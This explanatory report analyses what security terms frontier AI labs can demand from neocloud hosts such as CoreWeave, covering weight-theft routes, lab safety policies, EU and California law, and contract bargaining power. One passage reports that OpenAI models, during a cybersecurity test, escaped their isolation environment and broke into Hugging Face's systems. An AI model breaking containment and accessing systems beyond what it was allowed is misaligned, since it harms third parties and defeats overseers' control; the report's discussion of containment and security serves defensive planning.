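# What frontier AI labs can demand on security from the neoclouds that host them

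## Who rents computing to frontier labs, and what needs protecting

Frontier AI labs are the few companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They train and run those models in data centres full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Labs rent much of this hardware. At first they rented mainly from the general clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but since about 2023 they have increasingly used neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The company that runs the machines is the lab's host. When a lab rents, it puts its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on equipment that the host's employees can open, repair and restart. The security of the weights therefore depends partly on what the host has agreed to do.

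### Neoclouds and general clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out GPUs as one of many business services. Neoclouds sell little besides clusters of GPUs, the fast networks that join them and data centres designed for both, according to Built In's *AI’s Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush*. CoreWeave is the largest, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Evolution of the Neocloud*; others include Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and Nscale. Many began in cryptocurrency, including CoreWeave, which started in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto.

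Neoclouds got their opening in 2023, when demand for GPUs exceeded the general clouds' supply. Activant Capital, an investment firm, describes waiting lists and a price of nearly $300,000 a month for four servers with Nvidia's H100 chips. Neoclouds offered capacity sooner and for less. Verdict says their rates are two to seven times cheaper than those of the big clouds, though that range is too wide to be useful for pricing a particular contract.

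CoreWeave grew from ten data centres with about 70 megawatts of active power at the end of 2023 to 43 with more than 850 megawatts two years later, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Some of its customers are themselves clouds, and Microsoft alone accounted for about 67% of its revenue in 2025. OpenAI signed a deal worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025. In the announcement (CoreWeave, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described CoreWeave as an addition to what OpenAI already had from Microsoft, Oracle and Stargate, its joint venture with SoftBank. The shortage of 2023 does not explain all of this, because labs are still signing deals. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026.

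The most important difference for security may be who owns and runs the data centres. The general clouds own and run many of theirs, though they also lease some space. CoreWeave leases or licenses its existing space and tells investors that it does "not control the operation of these third-party facilities". It has only begun to develop its own sites, starting with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. A lab that rents from CoreWeave therefore usually depends on a landlord it has no contract with.

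### The layers of a rented cluster

A cluster is a stack of layers, and a different company can hold each one.

| Layer | What it includes | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Site, grid connection, generators, fuel | Landlord or utility; sometimes the host or the lab |
| Building | Halls, cooling, doors, guards | Landlord, host or lab |
| Servers and network | GPUs, storage, switches, cables | Usually the host |
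| Management plane | Systems that start, configure, update and repair servers | Usually the host, at least in part |
| Operating system | The system itself and the drivers for the chips | Host in a managed service; the lab can hold it on bare metal |
| Training or serving software | The lab's code, weights and data | The lab |

The order matters because each layer depends on those beneath it. The lab's software relies on the operating system, and the operating system starts from whatever the management plane loads onto the server. An attacker who controls a lower layer can often bypass the defences in the layers above it.

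The host's management plane can extend into a server that a customer has to itself. In CoreWeave's managed service, which uses the program Kubernetes to spread work over many servers, every server contains a data processing unit, a small separate computer that handles network traffic. This unit runs its own copy of Linux, independently of the server's operating system. CoreWeave runs these units and uses them to start servers over the network, enforce security rules and keep customers' traffic separate.

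### Who is responsible for what

Cloud companies divide duties with their customers through a "shared responsibility model". NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for its cloud partners, makes the operator responsible for everything from the physical site up to the host operating system, the virtualisation software and the systems that schedule work. The tenant is responsible for the applications it runs on top. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* similarly makes CoreWeave responsible for the platform, computing, network and physical layers, and the customer responsible for its data, its applications and who has access to them.

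In the managed service, CoreWeave supplies the operating system image and the drivers. The customer chooses when to install a new image and which driver version to keep, but when that version reaches the end of its life, CoreWeave moves the servers to a supported one. CoreWeave also runs the storage, while the customer must protect the data inside it. A customer can therefore be wholly responsible for a file without having sole access to it, since the file can sit on a disk CoreWeave operates and CoreWeave reserves access to customer data "only as needed for critical operations".

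A bare metal customer controls more of the software than an ordinary cloud customer does. In an ordinary cloud, the host's virtualisation software runs beneath the customer's operating system and can usually read its memory. A bare metal host rents out whole physical servers without that software, so the customer can install any operating system it chooses. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is a bare metal contract. It makes OpenAI solely responsible for the environment it deploys, while CoreWeave keeps the equipment and supplies "smart hands", the technicians who replace parts and cables.

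A lab that asks for bare metal gets rid of the virtualisation layer, but it has to negotiate separately for control of the operating system or any part of the management plane. CoreWeave's managed Kubernetes service, for example, runs on bare metal, but CoreWeave supplies the operating system.

### What a thief or saboteur could want

The model's weights are the first thing to protect because a single set of files holds the result of all the spending on training, as RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained in its report on securing them. Estimates at the time put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights, and the computing to run the model, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand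 tokens (word fragments). The thief can also remove the safeguards and pass the model on, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, and a rival state could wipe out years of technological lead.

Model weights are exposed for longer when the model is serving users than during training. They stay unchanged in GPU memory while the model answers millions of requests, so an attacker who can see only fragments has time to collect them and reconstruct the model, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in memory.

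Intermediate checkpoints are copies of a partly trained model that the lab saves during training so that it does not lose weeks of work if a server fails. CoreWeave advises customers to save them regularly because it automatically takes faulty servers out of service. Saving regularly makes training more reliable, but it also creates more files to protect. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model and may lack its safety training. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack vector.

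Training code is valuable for the methods in it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats such know-how as a second target alongside the weights, and one that is harder to isolate because it is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. Someone who glimpses a screen can learn some of it. Customer data, which includes whatever users type or upload and what the model answers, also needs protecting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that rivals can use a model's outputs to train an imitation and that attackers can use its inputs to plant a backdoor.

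Limits on outgoing data would not stop sabotage, such as altering training data or code, or shutting down a cluster during a long training run.

### Four routes that rental opens

RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights and found that attackers had used the vast majority of them against some kind of real system. Renting makes it easier to steal weights through the host's staff, management systems, suppliers and other tenants. According to *CloakLM*, labs that rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exposed in the same way, because they keep control of the software but give up physical control of the hardware.

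**The host's staff.** Technicians who replace failed GPUs have physical access to open servers. Support engineers also learn about the customers' work. CoreWeave has advertised for a *Bare Metal Support Engineer* to gain a deep understanding of customers' workloads and coordinate hardware repairs. An attacker can bribe or blackmail these employees, or get an accomplice hired. A $180 USB cable can give the attacker full remote control of a device. CoreWeave limits access to its infrastructure by role and need, and its security team monitors for insider threats. The experts RAND consulted differed widely on how feasible physical and human attacks are in general, but they largely agreed that insiders are a serious risk. In a leased building, the landlord's guards and electricians are also insiders.

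**The host's management systems.** An intruder can attack the systems that start and update servers without entering the building. These systems can reach many servers at once, so one break-in could affect several customers, and an attacker might load altered software before the lab's own defences start. The usual safeguard is to check firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. CoreWeave describes verification, from firmware up to container images, as "becoming integral" to how it brings new systems online, which suggests the work is still under way.

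**The host's suppliers.** CoreWeave makes none of its own components. All its GPUs come from Nvidia because its customer contracts require it, and three suppliers accounted for 60% of its purchases in 2025. This concentration leaves fewer companies to vet, but a compromise at one of them could spread through much of the fleet. The security of software suppliers and landlords matters too. CoreWeave's managed clusters include CrowdStrike security software by default. CoreWeave reviews the security of its data centre providers but warns investors that it cannot ensure their measures will be sufficient.

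**Other tenants.** *CloakLM* explains that a cloud's customers may share network segments, racks and, in some configurations, physical servers. A lab cannot audit these neighbours. If it rents bare metal, it no longer shares servers, but it may still share networks, storage or management systems, where it relies on the host to keep customers apart.

### How strong an attacker

RAND's report also introduced the scale that labs and security specialists now use. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank a system by the attackers it can probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort. SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 is meant to stop the few operations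 to which the most capable states give top priority. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable ones.

Renting helps at the bottom of this scale, because RAND counts the ordinary physical protection of a cloud provider's data centre towards SL1, and a small company would struggle to match that protection. SL4 calls for hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, a detailed log of everyone who enters and a ban on other devices nearby. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues adds shielded racks, and buildings that follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms holding secret intelligence. Security chiefs from OpenAI and the neocloud Fluidstack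 contributed to the draft, as did Anthropic's deputy security chief. Such features can't be added at short notice; according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

A lab can build these things into its own data centre. In a rented one it has to get them from the host, and it can make three demands:

- **A dedicated cluster:** machines reserved for the lab, which removes other tenants from the servers and, if the reservation is wide enough, from the network and the building.
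- **Its own staff on site:** people who do the sensitive work themselves or watch the host's technicians do it.
- **A security stack it controls:** the software, keys, monitoring and access rules that protect the cluster, if possible down to the management plane.

The supplier route stays largely open even if the host grants all three. A lab with a building to itself, its own staff on site and its own keys in the servers would still depend on chips and firmware made by other companies.

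## What labs have promised about security, and whether it reaches their hosts

A dedicated cluster, lab staff on site and a security stack that the lab controls all cost the host money or limit its freedom, so a lab needs good reasons to ask for them. It can point to its published safety policy and to laws in the European Union and California. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for both laws.

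Neoclouds have made fewer promises of their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. These include Microsoft and Amazon but not CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda or Nscale.

### What the labs have promised

Anthropic used to have an explicit rule about securing its models on other companies' machines. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for its more dangerous models. To meet this standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It also had to document how its models would meet the standard when deployed in a partner's environment with different safeguards. If it could not show that it met the standard, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling.

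On paper, then, a host with poor security could have delayed a release. But the rule covered training less clearly, because "deployed" fits a cloud that serves a model to users better than a cluster where a lab trains one.

The rule is missing from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and the change log records no later removal, so it probably dropped the rule then. The company plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, but says the specifics may change. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. RAND's SL4, the level meant to defend against state hackers, appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends roughly that level for models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts or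 greatly speed up AI research. It argues that if one lab paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace.

One provision in the new version could still affect hosts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, must review major contracts for consistency with it. The policy gives a deployment partnership as its example, but a cluster lease worth billions would presumably count too. However, the officer now has less to check such a lease against than under version 2.2.

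Version 2.2 had weakened the standard by taking "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, meaning insiders who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. This matters for rented machines because a host's technician who can open those servers seems to fit that definition. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. Its explanation does not cover hosts' employees, who add to that number.

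Some ASL-3 controls are easier to apply in a rented cluster than others. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic listed approval by several people for access to the weights, temporary permissions, central logs and fake weights as bait for intruders. A lab can run most of these itself if it controls the operating system. The plans also included staged break-ins and sweeps for listening devices. Anthropic did not specify whether these would happen in offices or data centres, but in a rented hall they would need permission from the host, and often from the landlord.

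OpenAI has no equivalent of the rule Anthropic dropped. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, requires security practices for models with "High" capability, meaning those that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The practices include data centre security, encryption, continuous vetting of suppliers, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. A host is a supplier in the ordinary sense, so the vetting should cover it. However, the list is in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards, even though OpenAI writes there that it "will require" these practices. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

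OpenAI went further in a statement about partner data centres abroad, promising that no person or company would get access to its systems or models without its direct approval. It added that some advanced models may be too risky to deploy in certain environments. Taken literally, the promise would require OpenAI to approve every technician who can reach its models. But the statement concerns OpenAI for Countries, its programme of international partnerships, so a host in the United States could reasonably argue that it does not apply there.

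OpenAI then tightened its requirements during 2026, mainly because of its own models. During a cybersecurity test, models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some research and required stronger isolation from the internet. In mid-August, many workloads were still waiting to move to environments that met the new standard. These measures are meant to contain models, while most weight security is meant to prevent theft, but both depend on networks and servers that a host may partly run.

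OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September the company classed its model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, so the duty extends to the training cluster. The framework gives a host little idea of what this duty involves. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 text did not specify the response to Critical models. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework.

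Google DeepMind moved towards stricter security in 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protection. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a new "Security Level 2+" standard but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Hosting is a smaller problem for this lab because its parent company runs many data centres. Google DeepMind can settle with another part of Google much of what Anthropic or OpenAI must negotiate with a supplier.

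### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is one if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the model's provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A lab that rents a cluster is therefore answerable for buildings and machines that it may neither own nor run.

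The duty falls on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A neocloud that only rents out servers is not the provider of its customer's model, so the duty does not pass to it by law. Cloud and data centre companies have cybersecurity duties under another EU law, the NIS2 directive, but these cover their services in general and set no standard for model weights.

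The AI Act does not define "adequate". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives more detail, and labs can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it meets Article 55.

A lab that signs must state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code then lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, which include:

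- a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit;
- hardware that shields the weights while they are in use, where appropriate;
- access to data centres only for people who need it, with regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices.

A lab may use other measures if they achieve the same aims. Even so, the list is more specific about data centres than Anthropic's or OpenAI's own policy.

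California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires large AI developers to publish their safety and security practices. It applies this duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their published frameworks must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but developers must follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

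SB 53 therefore makes a lab's own wording enforceable, which also gives the lab a reason to keep that wording general. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. Its sentence on data centres reads: "Physical security of hosting infrastructure is protected by access controls and inspections." The sentence doesn't specify who controls access or who inspects, so at a neocloud it would be true whether this was OpenAI, the host or the landlord. The document names the company responsible under each law, OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate documents, so its scaling policy does not set out all of its obligations under that law.

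### Who could check

The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a provider, evaluate its model and fine it a share of its worldwide turnover. But the AI Act gives the office no express right to enter a rented data centre for this purpose. The office would have to ask the lab for evidence, and the lab would need a contract that lets it collect this from the host.

California's attorney general would first have to learn of a problem. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. The EU Code is stricter and calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A lab would struggle to meet that deadline if its host took weeks to report the breach to it.

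Checks on the voluntary policies are weaker. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its security was good enough. Outside experts may also review its published risk reports, which describe security measures. OpenAI relies partly on standard security audits of its own controls. Companies commonly leave their cloud supplier's controls out of such audits and rely on the supplier's own audit reports, so even if OpenAI passes, the audit may reveal little about the data centre's security.

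OpenAI has proposed a law that would apply directly to some hosts. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require "inference providers", the services that host and run AI models, to secure the systems they control. A bare metal neocloud could argue that it isn't an inference provider, because it only supplies servers and the lab runs the model.

### What the lab has to get from its host

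For now, a host owes the lab the security their contract requires. The table restates the main promises and legal duties as contract terms a lab would need.

| What the lab has to do | Source of the duty | What it needs from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Know where every copy of the weights is | EU Code | Records of disks and servers, including those removed for repair |
| Keep stored weights encrypted | EU Code; OpenAI | Storage that works with the lab's own keys |
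| Restrict and inspect physical access | EU Code; OpenAI | Entry records and a right to inspect |
| Approve everyone with access | OpenAI, for partner sites abroad | Technicians' names in advance and a right to refuse them |
| Vet suppliers | OpenAI | Names of subcontractors and notice of changes |
| Detect and report a theft | EU Code | Logs from the management plane and prompt notice of a breach |
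| Get outside audits | OpenAI | Access for auditors, or recent reports on the host |

Some of these terms should be easy to obtain. A host that already pays for audits can share the reports at little cost, and it is unlikely to risk losing a large customer to keep its subcontractors' names secret. A right to refuse technicians is harder to obtain, because it complicates staffing and can delay repairs. Logs may also be harder to obtain if the management plane serves several customers, because they may contain information about the others.

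A host that leases its building can pass on only the rights its lease gives it. If CoreWeave's lease does not let it bring in a customer's inspectors, CoreWeave cannot promise a lab that right without first asking the landlord. A lab should ask to see the relevant parts of the lease before signing a hosting contract.

### "We are not allowed to accept less"

An outside constraint can strengthen a negotiator's position. If a house buyer's bank will not lend above a certain price, the seller gains nothing by pressing for more. Similarly, a lab can tell a host that it must have inspection rights because the law makes the lab responsible for the physical infrastructure. The host then has to grant those rights, find another way to meet the duty or lose the contract.

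OpenAI's pauses in 2026 make this kind of threat more believable. The company kept work on hold even though it reported that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A lab that stops its own work over security might also keep that work off a host's cluster. But OpenAI acted after a public incident and could see the danger for itself, which is different from turning down scarce chips over a risk that has not materialised.

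But a host can read these policies too, and will notice how much the lab decides for itself. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides and can act without the group, although the board can overrule the leadership. OpenAI is also gentle with the outside organisations that test its models, promising them "recommended security controls" for their riskier work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US regulation, objects that companies decide for themselves how much protection is enough. It contrasts this with the Pentagon, which stations inspectors in its contractors' factories.

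Vague standards can sometimes help a lab, because the host cannot prove that a particular demand goes beyond them. But the host can ask what the lab has accepted elsewhere. If the lab already runs similar models in another company's data centre without inspection rights, it will struggle to argue that its policy requires them here.

The reply is convincing for the voluntary policies and for SB 53, where the lab largely writes the standard it has to meet. It is weaker for the EU rules, because Article 55 explicitly covers physical infrastructure, the Code lists specific measures, and a regulator can fine the lab. In negotiations with a host, a lab would do best to cite the EU rules and attach the Code's list to the contract. Even then, the host may agree to the terms but charge heavily for them, especially if the lab has no other cluster to go to.

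## Who needs whom: contract size, scarcity and bargaining power

A lab can resist a high price for security if its host would struggle to replace the lab's business. Contract values are the easiest evidence of that dependence to find, and some are now very large, but a large contract can bind the lab as much as the host.

### The main deals

In 2025 OpenAI signed three contracts with CoreWeave worth up to about $22.4 billion in total, according to CoreWeave (2025). Meta followed with two orders, and CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which covers January to March 2026, gives the terms of the larger one.

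Anthropic made the biggest compute commitments of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, which owns large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. That is more than five times the combined value of OpenAI's three contracts with CoreWeave.

| Date | Customer and host | Value and end date | Type |
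|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 or earlier | Microsoft and CoreWeave | About $2.5 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 | Reserved capacity, with an option for more |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and CoreWeave | Up to $11.9 billion, to October 2030 | Reserved bare metal servers |
| May 2025 | OpenAI and CoreWeave | Up to $4 billion, to April 2029 | Expansion |
| September 2025 | Microsoft and Nebius | $17.4 billion, or $19.4 billion with extra capacity, to 2031 | Dedicated GPU capacity in New Jersey |
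| September 2025 | OpenAI and CoreWeave | Up to $6.5 billion, to May 2031 | Order form |
| September 2025 | Meta and CoreWeave | Up to $14.2 billion, to December 2031 | Order form |
| March 2026 | Meta and CoreWeave | Up to $21 billion, to December 2032 | New capacity, plus an earlier option |
| May to October 2026 | Anthropic and SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | Several deals for Nvidia GPUs |
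| 2026 | Anthropic and Nscale | About $45 billion | Cloud computing |
| 2026 | Anthropic and Lambda | About $35 billion | Cloud computing |

Most of these values are maximums. The row for Microsoft and CoreWeave gives revenue because CoreWeave reports Microsoft's share of its sales rather than a single contract value. OpenAI orders from CoreWeave under two master services agreements, from March and May 2025, so a security term in one does not automatically cover servers ordered under the other.

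### How far hosts depend on single customers

Microsoft used to provide most of CoreWeave's revenue, and its share was already 62% in 2024, according to *Primary documents*, a research wiki that quotes CoreWeave's annual report. The largest customer's share fell every quarter in 2026, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), which takes its latest figures from the July to September filing.

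| Period | CoreWeave's largest customer | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35% | 21% |
| 2024 | 62% | 15% |
| 2025 | 67% | Under 10% |
| January to March 2026 | 45% | 20% |
| April to June 2026 | 36% | 26% |
| July to September 2026 | 30% | 24% |

CoreWeave's quarterly filings identify these customers only by letters, which it can reassign in the next filing. The customer at 30% could be Microsoft, Meta or another company. Nebius depends about as heavily on its largest customer, which provided 33% of its revenue in the same quarter.

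Even a 30% share was worth about $1.1 billion to CoreWeave in that quarter, when the company paid $846 million in interest and made an operating profit of only $207 million. If that customer had stopped paying, CoreWeave would have had trouble covering its interest.

A host's backlog, the contracted revenue still to come, is a better guide to whom it will need next than its revenue, which comes from orders it has already started to fill. CoreWeave's backlog reached $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $104 billion in June (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). The backlog has also spread across more customers, with the largest making up about 85% of it at the start of 2025 and about 35% by that autumn, according to a summary of the *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

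At their full value, OpenAI's three contracts equalled about 40% of CoreWeave's backlog in September 2025 and 17% a year later. The true shares were lower, because the values are maximums and CoreWeave had already delivered some of the capacity, but the decline is clear enough. A lab can become less important to its host without buying any less if the host finds other customers. A lab that plans to sign now and ask for better security later may therefore have less bargaining power when it asks.

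### Before signing: each side's best alternative

A party's best alternative in a negotiation is what it would do if the talks failed. A seller with another buyer waiting can refuse awkward requests, and a buyer with another seller can walk away. Contract size matters mainly because it affects how hard each side would be to replace.

In 2026 CoreWeave had other buyers waiting. Finance chief Nitin Agrawal told analysts in August that several customers wanted each GPU the company brought online (CoreWeave, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The company had raised prices by about 25% in July and was passing on higher component costs. It expected contracts signed that quarter to earn margins five to ten percentage points above those of recent quarters. Gerut (2026) reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* that Intrator described near-term capacity as "effectively sold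 out".

Later results support the executives' account of demand, though they have good reason to describe it this way to investors. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) reports that prices rose by another 10% later in the summer, and that older GPUs cost 30% to 50% more than in the previous quarter. CoreWeave also raised its revenue and profit forecasts but not its forecast for the power it would have running, which is more consistent with higher prices than with extra capacity.

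Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to its own customers, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. Nvidia has reason to keep CoreWeave financially healthy, since it owns close to 13% of the company and supplies all of CoreWeave's GPUs.

A lab can turn to another neocloud, use a general cloud, build its own data centre or wait. Building takes too long for a model that is due next year. The general clouds have the most machines, but Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has started leasing data centres of its own, partly for this reason.

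Anthropic has also made its work easier to move. Over several years it built what it calls an orchestration layer, which assigns work across different clouds and several kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Labs normally have to adapt their software to each kind of chip, so a layer that already works with several makes it cheaper for Anthropic to leave a host and makes any threat to leave more believable.

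If every other host is sold out, however, the software can only move work onto capacity that Anthropic already rents and presumably wants for something else. Running a model at several hosts strengthens a lab's bargaining position, but it also gives attackers more places to try, because the lab has to protect the weights at every host.

#### Customers with cash

CoreWeave has plenty of customers but not enough cheap financing. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026 and that yields on some of its bonds have topped 16%. Intrator told analysts that most of CoreWeave's capital for 2027 would come from hardware partners and customer prepayments. The company expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

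A customer with cash could therefore offer to pay early and ask for security work in return, instead of a discount. CoreWeave pays an average of 7.9% on its debt, so a customer that pays $2 billion one year early saves CoreWeave about $158 million in interest. Global Data Center Hub says prepayments are the cheapest capital CoreWeave can raise, unless CoreWeave has granted undisclosed price concessions. Security concessions would be just as hard for outsiders to see.

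Meta and Microsoft can pay for data centres out of operating cash. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on investors and lenders, so raising the money for a prepayment may cost them as much as it saves CoreWeave. Any customer that prepays also loses the ability to withhold that money if the host neglects security.

### The $12 billion option that Microsoft passed up

In early 2025 Microsoft had an option to buy nearly $12 billion of extra capacity from CoreWeave. Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Microsoft chose not to use it and that OpenAI took the contract instead. Microsoft and CoreWeave declined to comment. The *Financial Times* had reported that Microsoft had walked away from some commitments, which CoreWeave disputed. Passing up an option does not break a commitment, because the customer was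 never obliged to buy.

CoreWeave quickly found a replacement, but it seems to have paid to get one. Judged by size alone, the loss should have been very damaging. Microsoft had provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue the year before, and CoreWeave was about to go public.

In March 2025 CoreWeave issued 9 million shares, worth $350 million at its IPO price, to an unnamed "strategic customer" as an incentive to sign a contract. The date and amount match the stock that CoreWeave had agreed to give OpenAI. The shares came to just under 2% of the company, too few to give OpenAI any control over how CoreWeave runs its data centres. They were more like a discount of about 3% on the $11.9 billion contract.

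CoreWeave may also have given OpenAI a long time to pay. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) covers a loan that depends on the OpenAI contract. It includes a test that compares what CoreWeave bills in one three-month period with the cash it projected for the same months a year later. This suggests CoreWeave expected to wait about a year for much of its money, although OpenAI seems to have paid some upfront.

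The host could replace its largest customer, but the new customer still got good terms because the host needed a signed contract that month. A lab can learn more about its bargaining power from knowing when its host is raising money or finishing a building than from the host's annual revenue.

A lab could also write its security requirements into an option for more capacity, so that they are settled before it urgently needs that capacity. Part of Meta's $21 billion order in March 2026 came from an option it already held.

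### After signing

Most of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the lab pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Customer commitments account for 98% of CoreWeave's revenue. A lab that leaves over a security dispute must pay for a replacement cluster and, unless its contract lets it leave for that reason, keep paying for the original capacity.

Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing and must pay much of it however little it uses (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice. Both make a threat by Anthropic to abandon a cluster less convincing.

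A lab with the right to leave would still find it hard to switch hosts. It would have to copy very large amounts of data, adapt its software to another network and vet another host's staff and building. Any training run in progress would have to stop and restart from a checkpoint. The lab might put up with a known security weakness to avoid all this, and its current host can guess that it might.

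Signing also commits the host. CoreWeave spends most of the money for a typical five-year contract at the beginning and recovers it from the customer's payments. If the customer stopped paying, CoreWeave would still have the debt, but it would also have the GPUs, and in 2026 even old ones were easy to rent out. CoreWeave recently signed a contract running into 2029 for a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Security features are harder to reuse. If a lab asks for a special network or a rebuilt hall, the host has to consider whether the next tenant will pay for it.

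A customer regains some leverage when the host misses a deadline. In 2025 a CoreWeave data centre was late, and Fortune (2025) reported that the affected customer accepted a new delivery schedule and a later end date. CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. The customer was in a good position to ask for something in return, including better security, though any such deal would normally stay private.

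New orders also give a lab bargaining power. Under a master services agreement, each purchase has its own order form, so a lab that keeps growing can negotiate again with each order. OpenAI ordered three times between March and September 2025. Buying five years' worth at once allows a more impressive announcement and probably a lower price, but the lab may then have little to offer the host in year two.

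### Whether lenders can block a change

Even if the lab and the host agree on a change, the host's lenders may have a say, because neoclouds often borrow against their customers' contracts. CoreWeave, for example, transferred OpenAI's March 2025 contract to a subsidiary, which borrowed with another CoreWeave company to buy servers. OpenAI's payments repay the loan, and CoreWeave guarantees it. Lenders charge less for such loans because they rely on the customer as well as CoreWeave. According to Dina, early talks in November 2026 on a new loan of this kind pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on CoreWeave's junk bonds.

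The lenders protect themselves by restricting changes to the contracts behind the loan. CoreWeave's loan agreement, which it amended in December 2025, has two rules on this:

- CoreWeave's subsidiary may not change an important part of a "Material Project Contract" in a way that is material and adverse to the lenders.
- For other changes that are material to the lenders, it needs consent from the banks that arranged the loan, Morgan Stanley and MUFG, if they still hold more than half of their original share. The banks may not unreasonably refuse or delay.

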